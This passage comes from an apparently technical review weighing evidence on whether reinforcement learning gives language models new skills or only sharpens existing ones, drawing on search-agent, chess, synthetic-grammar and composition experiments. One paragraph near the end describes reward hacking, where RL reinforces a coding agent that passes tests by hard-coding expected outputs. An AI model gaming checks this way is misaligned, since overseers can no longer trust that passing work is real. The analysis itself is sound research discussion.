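The usual test for paired results like these looks only at the questions whose status changed. If training made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With six such questions, chance would produce a split of 5 to 1 or more lopsided about 22% of the time, so it could easily explain the central result. Chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as the 9 to 1 between RL and SFT only about 2% of the time, but this is one of nine such comparisons that the design allows. For SFT's 3 to 7 against the starting model, the figure is about 34%, so the claim that SFT shrank the model's coverage is weak as well.

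The maths control gives a sense of the noise. SFT on search transcripts gained five maths problems and lost none, but this is probably noise, since transcripts of keyword searches are unlikely to teach competition maths. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about 6% of the time, and RL's result on bridge questions was less lopsided.

Much of this noise comes from questions that a model rarely solves. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time. Ten such questions would produce about two apparent gains and two apparent losses between two identical models. There were evidently quite a few of them, because the starting model kept solving new bridge questions as sampling continued, raising its score from 67.5% at 16 attempts to 77% at 64.

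Zhai and colleagues checked their counts by redrawing 64 attempts per question from the observed success rates a thousand times. They report that the 5 to 1 split is not an artefact of sampling, but their intervals for RL's gains (2 to 8) and losses (1 to 5) on bridge questions overlap. The redrawn RL model also solves only 77 questions on average, compared with the 81 observed, because questions it had solved only once or twice often go unsolved in the redraws. Its lead over the starting model shrinks from four questions to a little over two.

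The lead of four was also not stable across training. At step 850, the same run had solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the starting model. A second RL run, with a bonus for retrieving new combinations of paragraphs, also reached 78 before a hardware conflict stopped it at step 700. Nobody repeated the main run with a different random seed.

Because RL trained on both kinds of search question, a fairer reading in its favour pools them. RL then gained ten questions and lost two, a split that chance would match only about 4% of the time. That is modest evidence of wider coverage. Zhai and colleagues describe the gain as substantial on bridge questions and small on comparison questions, and attribute the difference to searches that depend on each other. But the counts don't support that explanation, because RL gained five questions and lost one on each kind.

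The results by search limit also count against that explanation. These are the bridge questions solved within 64 attempts:

| Searches allowed | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With a single search, the starting model solved 67 of the questions that are supposed to need two. This is probably because the pool has only ten paragraphs, so a search on the question's own words can directly find the one with the answer, and 64 attempts give the model many chances to do so. Allowing a second search added nine questions, and allowing more added almost none. The RL-trained model led by four questions whether one, two or five searches were allowed, so learning to chain searches cannot explain most of its lead.

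The search limit had a different effect on comparison questions. With one attempt and at most two searches, the starting model scored 31.6% and the RL-trained model 29.9%. When the limit rose to five searches, the starting model fell to 18.6%, while the RL-trained model scored 27.8%. Zhai and colleagues prove that allowing more rounds can never lower the score, but their proof assumes that the agent behaves the same way under every limit. The starting model apparently kept searching when it should have answered. RL mostly corrected this, which is a real improvement and an ordinary case of sharpening.

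### Shifting the odds

Zhai and colleagues argue that RL reweights strategies the starting model already had. Across 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model produced about 40 distinct sequences of searches, the RL model 45 and the SFT model 15. They also measured how predictable the RL model's successful transcripts were to the starting model, using perplexity (lower is more predictable). Perplexity was 2.07 for search queries and 3.08 for reasoning, so RL had changed what the agent did with a search result more than what it searched for. Both values were higher for SFT transcripts (2.73 and 3.93).

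In each of the five bridge questions that only the RL model solved, the starting model had found the first paragraph and then gone wrong. Sometimes it asked the first question again in other words, and sometimes it picked out the wrong name. The RL model's first search was nearly identical to the starting model's, but it copied the right name into its second. Five questions are only anecdotal evidence, but this is what we would expect if RL builds on skills learned in pretraining.

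Reweighting can still count as expansion when each model gets 64 attempts at a question. If RL raised the chance of solving a question from 0.1% to 5% per attempt, the starting model would fail all 64 attempts 94% of the time, and the RL model would do so 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues define expansion more strictly, as solving something the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts, and 64 failed attempts cannot establish that the starting model would never succeed.

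The training set-up also favoured reweighting. For a question that the model solves with probability p, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives the chance that a group of n rollouts contains the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this is 34% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 32. Zhai and colleagues used groups of eight and went through their questions ten times, so each question got 80 rollouts. If the starting model solved a question once in a thousand attempts, and RL did not raise that rate, the chance of even one success to learn from was about 8%. Any progress on such questions had to come from training on easier ones.

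SFT and RL used the same 200 questions, but RL involved much more training. The SFT model trained for about 12 minutes on 200 transcripts written to a template, while the RL model generated 16,000 rollouts of its own over 55 hours. SFT still scored higher on comparison questions with one attempt, at 39.8% against 27.8% for RL. SFT's narrow set of search sequences hurts it most when k, the number of attempts, is large, because variety helps more there.

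SFT does not generally damage search agents. In *CAFE* (2026), the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that need long searches through a fixed set of documents. SFT raised that to 5.3%, and GRPO after SFT raised it to 6.8%. Results for larger search agents vary with the RL method. In *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025), RL added 12.3 points to a 32-billion-parameter SFT model on BrowseComp, which uses the open web. In *Glasseek* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model reached 55.5% on BrowseComp from SFT alone. Standard RL then lowered its score by 8.5 points because long searches exceeded the amount of text the model could take in. A version of RL that compressed earlier text and adjusted the update rule raised the score by 6.1 points instead. These are all average scores, so they cannot be used to tell sharpening from expansion.

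### Other models and longer tasks

The broadest follow-up is *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used PASS@(k,T) with four starting models and three RL algorithms. The tasks were a grid game (FrozenLake), programming with test feedback (DeepCoder-MT), tool calls (BFCL), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench), with limits of 10 to 70 turns. On all five, the RL models stayed ahead of their starting models up to 128 attempts. These results support wider coverage much more strongly than six changed questions do.

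The study's design limits this evidence in two ways. First, none of the four starting models is a base model, and one had learned from transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL. Second, Zhu and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which discards the least probable options for each token, roughly the last 10% of probability. A solution that depends on a discarded token cannot appear, however many times the model is sampled. The setting was the same for the starting and trained models, but it harms the starting model more often because its correct next step is more often an unlikely one.

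Their main finding concerns T. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO, with a quarter of the turns and with all of them:

| Task (full turn limit) | Before, quarter | After, quarter | Before, full | After, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
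| BFCL (24) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

With few turns, the RL model was worse on all four, although PPO, another RL algorithm, kept a lead on FrozenLake and BFCL. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but any programming problem can be solved in one, because the model can submit a complete program on its first turn. RL made the model's first submissions worse, even though it improved the final results.

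To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put Qwen3-4B before and after RL in identical situations and compared the next actions. The RL model's action was better in 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones, so RL had not improved the typical step. Then they planted mistakes by making a bad move in the game or having a weaker model damage the code. After these mistakes, the RL model chose the better action about two-thirds of the time, and it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the starting model. Of 191 tool-call errors that the models had made themselves, the RL model fixed 41.4% on the next turn, against 27.2% for the starting model.

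So on these tasks RL mainly taught the model to recover from failed attempts, which explains why the gain disappears when there are no turns left for a second try. This depended partly on the training conditions. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training and told the model the limit, its programming score with a quarter of the turns rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the starting model's. Its score with all the turns did not fall.

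They also offer an explanation for the wider coverage. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model assigned the RL model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over whole successful transcripts, including the reasoning, these small differences multiplied, and the gap in log-probability between the two models grew to about 228, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹. But this factor compares the probabilities of one exact transcript, and a task usually has a vast number of successful ones. The starting model's chance of completing the task some other way could be far higher, and only repeated sampling can measure it.

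*Explore More, Drift Less* studies the question on a longer task, AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns to operate everyday apps. RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised Qwen3-14B by more than 50 points, to 86.9% on the normal test set, without prior SFT on the task. The paper presents this as RL expanding what the model can do, but average success could rise just as much if RL made the model more reliable at tasks it already completed one time in ten. With 64 attempts at each of those tasks, the starting model would solve nearly all of them without RL.

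## Small models whose pretraining data is fully known

To show that RL taught a model a skill, an experimenter has to show that the model lacked the skill beforehand. This is close to impossible for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text. Repeated sampling can only show that the model rarely produces a solution. Searching the pretraining text would not show that the skill was absent either, because developers seldom publish that text, and a skill such as working outwards from the middle of a nested expression is spread over millions of examples that need not resemble the test question. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses only synthetic tasks because it treats these opaque corpora as a central obstacle.

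Yuan and colleagues got around the problem by keeping an ordinary pretrained model and inventing skills it could not have learned from any web page. Abdulsalam and colleagues instead pretrained a small model from scratch on invented data, so they knew every kind of step in its pretraining data.

### A language of twenty letters

Abdulsalam and colleagues generated their data from a rewrite grammar with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three replacement strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share a string. A legal step either expands a letter into one of its strings or contracts a string back into its letter. The pretraining text consists of random walks that start from a random word and take 5 to 50 legal steps. Each line records one step as the word before, the action and the word after. The text therefore contained many legal steps, but no walk that aimed at a goal and no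 line that made two steps at once.

In the RL task, the model's goal is to contract a word back to a single letter within 256 tokens. The experimenters make the word by expanding that letter several times. At difficulty 1, all the contractions fit within the limit when written one per line. Difficulty 2 requires one more contraction than fits, and difficulty 3 requires two more. RL training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to 5.

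The reward is 1 if the lines have the right format, each line starts with the word that ended the previous line, and the final word is the right letter. Otherwise it is 0. The reward does not depend on whether the steps are legal, but the experimenters can check this because they know every rule.

Suppose that b can expand to dff, c to ae, and a to bc, and that the model has to reduce dffae to a:

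| Route | Words written |
|---|---|
| One contraction per line | dffae → bae → bc → a |
| Last two contractions fused | dffae → bae → a |
| First two made at once | dffae → bc → a |

The paper calls the fused step from `bae` to `a` a macro contraction, and the double step from `dffae` to `bc` a parallel contraction. Both are valid because they only combine legal steps. Any other rewrite that is not a single legal step counts as spurious. Every line contains the whole word twice, so a shortcut on a long word saves many tokens.

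### From single steps to shortcuts

Before RL, the model made 1,024 attempts at each of 16 held-out problems per difficulty. It solved 10 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. All 32,768 attempts at those last two levels failed, which puts the average chance of success per attempt below about 0.01%. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after RL, the model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

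They compared RL with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples attempts in the same way but trains the model to imitate the successful ones. RFT improved faster at first, then levelled off, while RL kept improving and gained most on the hardest problems. RFT's fast start is expected, because the paper proves that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods change the weights in the same direction.

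With few samples, RFT and GRPO behave differently. RFT imitates every line of a successful attempt, including spurious steps that did no harm. GRPO discourages such a step if it is more common among the failed attempts at the same problem. Both methods produced many non-standard steps, but most of RFT's were spurious, while GRPO's became increasingly valid.

Early in RL training, successful attempts consisted mostly of single contractions. Macro contractions started to become more common at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. The model found new macros fastest at around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

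Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL built complete solutions that the pretrained model did not have. Their figures complicate this a little, because the pretrained model solved four problems at difficulties 2 and 3, where no series of single contractions fits in 256 tokens. Those solutions must have involved some step that the model never saw in pretraining, either a valid shortcut or an illegal jump that landed on the right letter. RL probably had a few shortcuts to reinforce from the start.

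The token limit matters even more. The hard problems use the same rules as the easy ones and are hard only because the plain route is too long to fit within the limit. With a larger limit, the pretrained model might solve some of them one contraction at a time, as it does at difficulty 1. The experiment shows expansion within a fixed answer length, but it does not show that the pretrained model would fail at every length.

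### What pretraining had to supply

Whether the same RL procedure reliably produced shortcuts depended on the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random walks used for pretraining favoured contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, an unweighted walk contracts a quarter of the time, while a weight of 4, their default, raises this to 4/7. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions under RL. With a higher weight, they developed them earlier and more often.

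A higher weight makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the experimenters built a dataset with as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer of them in a row. The model pretrained on it behaved like the one pretrained without weighting. They conclude that pretraining data has to contain sustained reductions, and that many isolated contractions cannot replace them.

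A simpler explanation is also possible. A model that rarely makes several contractions in a row rarely reduces a long word to a single letter, so fewer of its groups of four attempts contain a success to learn from. Under either explanation, RL produced the shortcuts, and the order of steps in the pretraining text determined whether it could.

### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

The grammar's letters are arbitrary, so the small model might have memorised rewarded strings without learning an operation. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of gates, each computing a value from the inputs or from earlier gates. If the first gate is B XOR B and the second is A XOR the first, the plain route is to simplify the first gate to 0 and then the second to A. The shortcut goes from A XOR (B XOR B) to A in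 one line.

The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. They then used SFT to teach the model what each token does and how to remove one gate at a time, without showing it any of the shortcuts they planned to study. Finally, they trained it using GRPO with a reward for the final answer only and a limit of 128 tokens.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit when worked through one gate at a time. It rarely solved the 160 longer circuits, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it solved 57 of those 160 within 16 attempts each. It solved 27 of the 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 of the 40 that required saving two, 6 of the 40 that required saving three, and 4 of the 40 that required saving four. All 57 solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and an exact check of each step found no invalid shortcuts.

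RL had required two shortcuts, and the model applied them correctly in all 42 circuits where they fitted, each time with different variable names. It also used a third, which reduces X OR (Y XOR Y) to X, in seven of nine circuits, although neither training stage had shown or required it. All three shortcuts delete a part of the expression that has a constant value. The absorption law, which reduces (X AND Y) OR X to X, deletes a part whose value can vary, and the model never applied it in the 11 circuits where it could have.

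This test has a problem that the grammar avoids, because Qwen3-4B has almost certainly read that the XOR of a value with itself is 0. The comparison also starts from the SFT checkpoint, and SFT trained the model to remove one gate per line, which may have suppressed shortcuts that Qwen3-4B would otherwise have written. Absorption is also a standard textbook law, so its absence is some evidence against RL having merely brought out Boolean algebra the model already knew. The token limit matters here too, since a model that solves 39 of 40 short circuits would probably solve many of the longer ones if it had enough tokens to write out every step.

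### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. They first taught these functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. The model worked out a function's output for an input string with the code in its prompt, and the experimenters kept the correct attempts. They then permanently removed the code from the prompts and trained the model on these attempts, so it had to remember what each function did from its name.

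The second stage used nested calls. In an example from a summary of Yuan and colleagues' paper, the model has to predict what func_2(func_16(x), 3) returns when x is "tiheass". The experimenters split the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one and tested on combinations from the other. The model had therefore learned the test functions individually but had not practised combining them. The table shows its accuracy on the test functions:

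| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% to 30% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but did little for combinations. RL on pairs also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions, from about 1% to 15%, and the model solved some combinations of five. Giving the starting model more attempts closed the gap on problems with one or two functions, much as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, but not on these harder problems. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks which mix easy and hard problems can therefore hide a new skill.

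The gain still shrinks quickly as more functions are combined. If the trained model got each function right 80% of the time, independently, it would solve 64% of pairs, 51% of triples and 41% of combinations of four. The measured scores for three and four functions are well below those figures. RL therefore taught the model to carry a result from one function to the next, but the model did this less reliably in longer chains.

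The advantage of training on combinations also appears in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which used operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. RL on single insertions or deletions brought little or no gain on sequences that mixed the two, while RL on sequences improved performance on the sequences and largely preserved it on the single operations. Models trained with SFT on worked solutions did well on problems of the training size but much worse on larger ones, where RL-trained models held up better.

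### When RL does not teach composition

Some experiments found no such gain. In *Select and Improve*, RL only lengthened chains that SFT had already introduced. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models by RL directly on combinations of four string functions, and accuracy stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then added ten points with half the token budget of the direct run. Because good examples of composition helped so much here, RFT's failure in Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that imitation cannot teach composition.

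These results can be reconciled by looking at how often each model succeeded when RL began. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their starting model already solved a few per cent of triples, so RL had successes to reinforce. The other two studies started RL on longer chains, which their models almost never solved. This suggests that RL can extend a composition the model sometimes gets right, but that a model that almost never succeeds first needs easier tasks or examples.

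*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. Its models wrote short programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. After SFT on single operations, RL produced no two-step programs. After SFT on two-step programs, RL raised the success rate within 64 attempts (pass@64) by 2.1 points, but it made no difference with 256 or more attempts and did not improve three- or four-step programs.

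The difference probably lies in what the model has to work out. A question about nested string functions lists the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. Ma and Anand's model is given examples of inputs and outputs and has to work out which operations connect them. With 119 operations there are about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million triples, though fewer are possible because some operations don't fit together. Random attempts will rarely find the right triple, and a pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

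They also found that the examples had to require composition. Mirroring a grid horizontally and then vertically does not, because it is the same as rotating the grid by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in their language. After SFT on two-step programs with such one-step equivalents, an 8-billion-parameter model had a pass@64 of 0.6% on two-step problems, compared with 18.3% after SFT on programs with no shorter equivalent.

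RL also failed to produce a method the model lacked. *Select and Improve* used arithmetic modulo 11 with renamed numbers. Some problems required applying a series of steps to a known number, and others required finding the unknown starting number. SFT taught one group of models to reason forwards from the start of the steps and another to use a random mixture of forward and backward reasoning. Both groups then trained with RL on problems with six to nine steps.

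The mixed models improved from 47% to 96%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. The forward-only models stayed at 11% on problems with an unknown start, where guessing among 11 symbols is right 9% of the time. They were occasionally rewarded on these problems, but lucky guesses share no method that RL could strengthen.

### Whether a composition is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. Their result meets this definition, but the definition is debatable. Someone who knows two functions can work out how to combine them without learning anything more about the world, so a sceptic may say RL only prompted the model to use what it already knew.

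Knowing the parts does not guarantee being able to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirmed that models often fail questions that chain two facts even when they can answer each half. In the string experiment, scores were 90% on single functions but under 25% on pairs. And if combinations never counted as new, hardly any programming skill would, because every program is a combination of basic instructions.

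A stronger objection is that the model could combine functions before RL. Llama-3.1-8B learned from web text that includes code with nested calls, and Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that such a model may already contain the pattern that RL then amplifies. The first training stage may even have hidden this ability, since it trained the model to answer after one function. The errors that RL reduced included ignoring the composition altogether, which fits this explanation. After RL, 55% of the remaining failures were mistakes about a single function.

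Yuan and colleagues also found that RL on string functions helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills separately scored 35% on three-number puzzles after RL on string combinations alone. If a general habit carried over to arithmetic, the experiment doesn't show whether RL taught it or brought it back into use from pretraining.

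The grammar study avoids this objection because its model was pretrained only on single legal steps. It therefore provides the best evidence of the three experiments for a new procedure, within its token limit. But Park and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. Going from two nested functions to four partly means repeating the same routine.

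None of these experiments shows RL teaching a model a basic skill it lacked. *From Atomic to Composite* reports that removing any one basic skill makes the gains from RL on new combinations collapse. The forward-only models in *Select and Improve* never learned to work backwards. On this evidence, RL can teach a model to connect and compress steps, but the steps come from earlier training.

### What agent work adds

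In these tasks, the model writes a solution from memory and gets no feedback except a single number at the end, so it must already know every rule it needs. An agent can read the documentation of an unfamiliar library or run a command to see what it does. Over many rollouts, RL could teach the model to remember what it discovers this way. The synthetic experiments may therefore understate what RL can teach an agent.

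Small models may also make RL look less likely to reinforce cheating than it is in practice. In the grammar, RL discouraged illegal steps because they were more common in failed attempts. But if a coding agent can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected output, that trick will be more common in successful attempts, and RL will reinforce it. Nobody can list every bad way to repair a program the way an experimenter can find every illegal step in a grammar.

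These tasks are much shorter than an autonomous agent's work. The grammar allows 256 tokens, the circuits 128, and the string problems at most six functions. Each line of the grammar also shows the complete current word, so the model never has to remember anything from further back. An agent working for hours has to recall what it read in a file much earlier and keep its changes in one place consistent with changes in another.

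The nearest synthetic equivalent is a task that splits into branches and merges them again. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested models on building segment trees, which combine results from separate parts of a list. The models were almost perfect on single steps, but after RL on single steps, their accuracy on whole trees was near zero for larger problems. RL on whole trees worked much better, though accuracy still fell sharply as the problems grew. A pilot on tool-calling benchmarks in the same paper gives preliminary evidence that training on whole tasks also improves single steps there more than training on single steps improves whole tasks.

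## How much pretraining reinforcement learning needs

If RL mostly combines steps that a model learned in earlier training, its gains should depend on how much earlier training there was. Testing this requires pretraining many models by different amounts and then running RL on each, which is very expensive with ordinary language models. Shen and colleagues used chess instead, because small models can play it passably and a program can check every move.

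### Chess models in three stages

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as castling. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, so the training data contains no ordinary language.

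SFT then taught the models to consider several lines of play before moving. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed lines, which the experimenters joined into a reasoning trace made entirely of moves. The answer that followed the trace was the line that a checker, such as the chess engine Stockfish, rated best.

RL used about 62,000 puzzles, mostly easy ones, with eight rollouts in each group. The model played one side and the environment played the other. The model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The test set had 1,480 other puzzles in five difficulty bands, but the average scores leave out the hardest band, which the models rarely solved.

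The main comparison covers 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each pretrained by several different amounts before SFT and RL.

### A formula for the returns to RL

In most runs, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised pass@1 by about the same amount. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to each run:

R(C) = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the compute spent on RL, counted in arithmetic operations, and R(C) is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt. C_ref is a reference amount of 10²⁰ operations, R_ref is the score at that amount, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. For example, if R_ref were 0.40 and B were 0.05, the model would score 0.35 at 10¹⁹ operations and 0.30 at 10¹⁸.

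They then asked whether pretraining could predict R_ref and B. Their combined formula, for a model with N parameters pretrained on T tokens, is

R(C, N, T) = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model had not trained on. f rises as the loss falls, so a model that predicts human moves better also solves more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99 at the reference amount of RL and −0.93 with very little RL. Cursor reports a similar link between loss and reward for its coding models.

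The slope, given by the function g, grows with both the number of pretraining tokens and the size of the model, but more with tokens. In fits that left out one model size at a time, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The straight line cannot continue forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues treat it as the middle of an S-shaped curve. They fitted the line on two bands of intermediate difficulty because the strongest models had nearly reached their limit on easy puzzles, so their gains there looked small.

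Only the 20-million-parameter models received enough RL to show where their performance levels off. Across ten runs, their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. If larger models behave the same way, extra RL cannot fully make up for missing pretraining.

To test the formula, the experimenters predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was about two points, or one point when they used the measured loss instead of estimating it from N and T. It rose to nearly five points when they left out all the runs of the largest size, so the formula is least reliable for models bigger than those it was fitted on. The formula predicts a run's overall level much better than its shape. When the loss had to be estimated, it fitted the typical run worse than a flat line at that run's average.

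### Dividing a compute budget

With a fixed budget, more RL means less pretraining. For each model size, Shen and colleagues looked for the split with the highest pass@1. At small budgets, the best split gave nearly everything to pretraining, because RL gains little from a weak starting point. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the largest of the four.

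The direction of this trend is more reliable than the percentages, because scores hardly change over a fairly wide range of splits. The percentages are also shares of arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations can take a different amount of time in RL than in pretraining.

RL raised pass@16 for the smallest model, quickly at first and then slowly, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on further pretraining often raised it more. For these larger models, RL mainly improved reliability, while pretraining increased the range of puzzles they could solve.

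This fits the elicitation account, with two reservations. Sixteen attempts is a small number, and the models went through SFT between pretraining and RL. The SFT traces came from a 200-million-parameter model that was a stronger player, so some of the smaller models' ability at the start of RL came from that model.

### What changed on easy and hard puzzles

A flat pass@16 could mean that RL changed little except the model's confidence. Shen and colleagues tested this on a 50-million-parameter model. They used 128 reasoning traces per puzzle to estimate the probability of each legal move before and after RL.

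If RL only sharpened the model, raising all the old move probabilities to the same power should roughly reproduce the new ones. After 750 steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Karan and Du's power-sampling results are compatible with this because they sharpened whole replies, which also changes the reasoning the model writes and can shift its final moves unevenly.

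On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the correct move more likely when it was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

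Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, which slightly overstates their rarity. A move with a 4% probability appears at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, and almost always appears at least once in 128 attempts. Promoting such a move counts as sharpening under this report's definition, although it can still turn a puzzle the model usually fails into one it usually solves.

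RL also led the models to consider more alternatives in their reasoning traces and choose better among them, but not to look further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained the first four moves of a solution. Longer tasks may therefore benefit less from RL than these averages suggest.

### The same pattern in a maths model

Chess differs from language, so Shen and colleagues repeated the test with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from maths web pages, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same SFT on worked solutions and the same RL on about 25,000 maths problems.

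Again, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But the pretraining text was mostly maths, so the experiment cannot show whether general text would have helped as much.

### Starting RL before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* how early in pretraining RL can begin to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them maths, and ran RL from versions saved during that training. They compared this with SFT alone and with the usual order of SFT followed by RL.

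RL helped after surprisingly little pretraining. At 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the GSM8K school word problems in one attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, even though RL alone used no worked solutions after pretraining.

Even a 2% success rate gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. If every question had that rate, a group of 32 rollouts, the size used here, would contain at least one success about 48% of the time. The true figure was probably lower, since Bansal and colleagues measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt.

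The early results also depended on the random seed, which determines the samples the model happens to draw. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal and others not at all. The February 2026 blog version of *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* reports the best of four seeds for these early versions of the model, so 18% shows what RL can achieve at that stage rather than its typical result. Training reward did not always distinguish failed runs from successful ones. In one example, a failed run and a successful run had nearly the same training reward, but on held-out problems the failed run earned only the small bonus for correct formatting.

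On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL improved every version by 5% to 10% but never matched SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. They also added 10 billion tokens of mostly maths text to the smaller model's pretraining. This increased the gains from RL substantially, and RL alone then matched SFT alone.

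This agrees with the chess result that pretraining data affects RL gains more than model size does. But over a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems. Next-token training on such solutions is close to SFT, so part of what was counted as pretraining had already taught the model how to answer the test questions.

### Expansion, sharpening and the order of training

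Bansal and colleagues also found that the effect of RL on GSM8K depended on whether SFT came first. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues reported. When RL started directly from the pretrained model, both rose. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening in earlier studies came largely from the SFT stage, because a model that has already seen worked solutions has less to discover.

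That explanation seems incomplete, because Yue and colleagues found little or no gain at 256 attempts even when RL started directly from a base model. A gain at 32 attempts may disappear with more attempts. The starting model's strength probably matters too, since the 1-billion-parameter model had far more left to learn than the Qwen2.5 models.

From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL had similar pass@32 scores. Whichever came first, RL or SFT, widened coverage.

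In those comparisons, SFT used one worked solution per problem. When it used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32. So varied examples can provide coverage that the model's own exploration does not. But SFT also lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged.

### How much exposure is enough

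Synthetic data lets researchers vary how much a model sees of one skill in pretraining. Charlie Zhang and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations and pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of them. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

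In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. RL then used 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

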